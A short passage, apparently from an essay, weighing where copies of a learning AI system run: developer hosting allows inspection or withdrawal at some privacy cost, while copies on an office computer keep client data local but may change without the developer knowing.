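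The choice also depends on where the copies run. If the developer hosts them all, it can inspect or withdraw any of them, with some loss of privacy. If an agent's copy runs on an office computer, the clients' information can stay there, but the developer may not find out that the copy has changed. Agents who might be liable for what their copy learns could also decide not to use a copy that learns.
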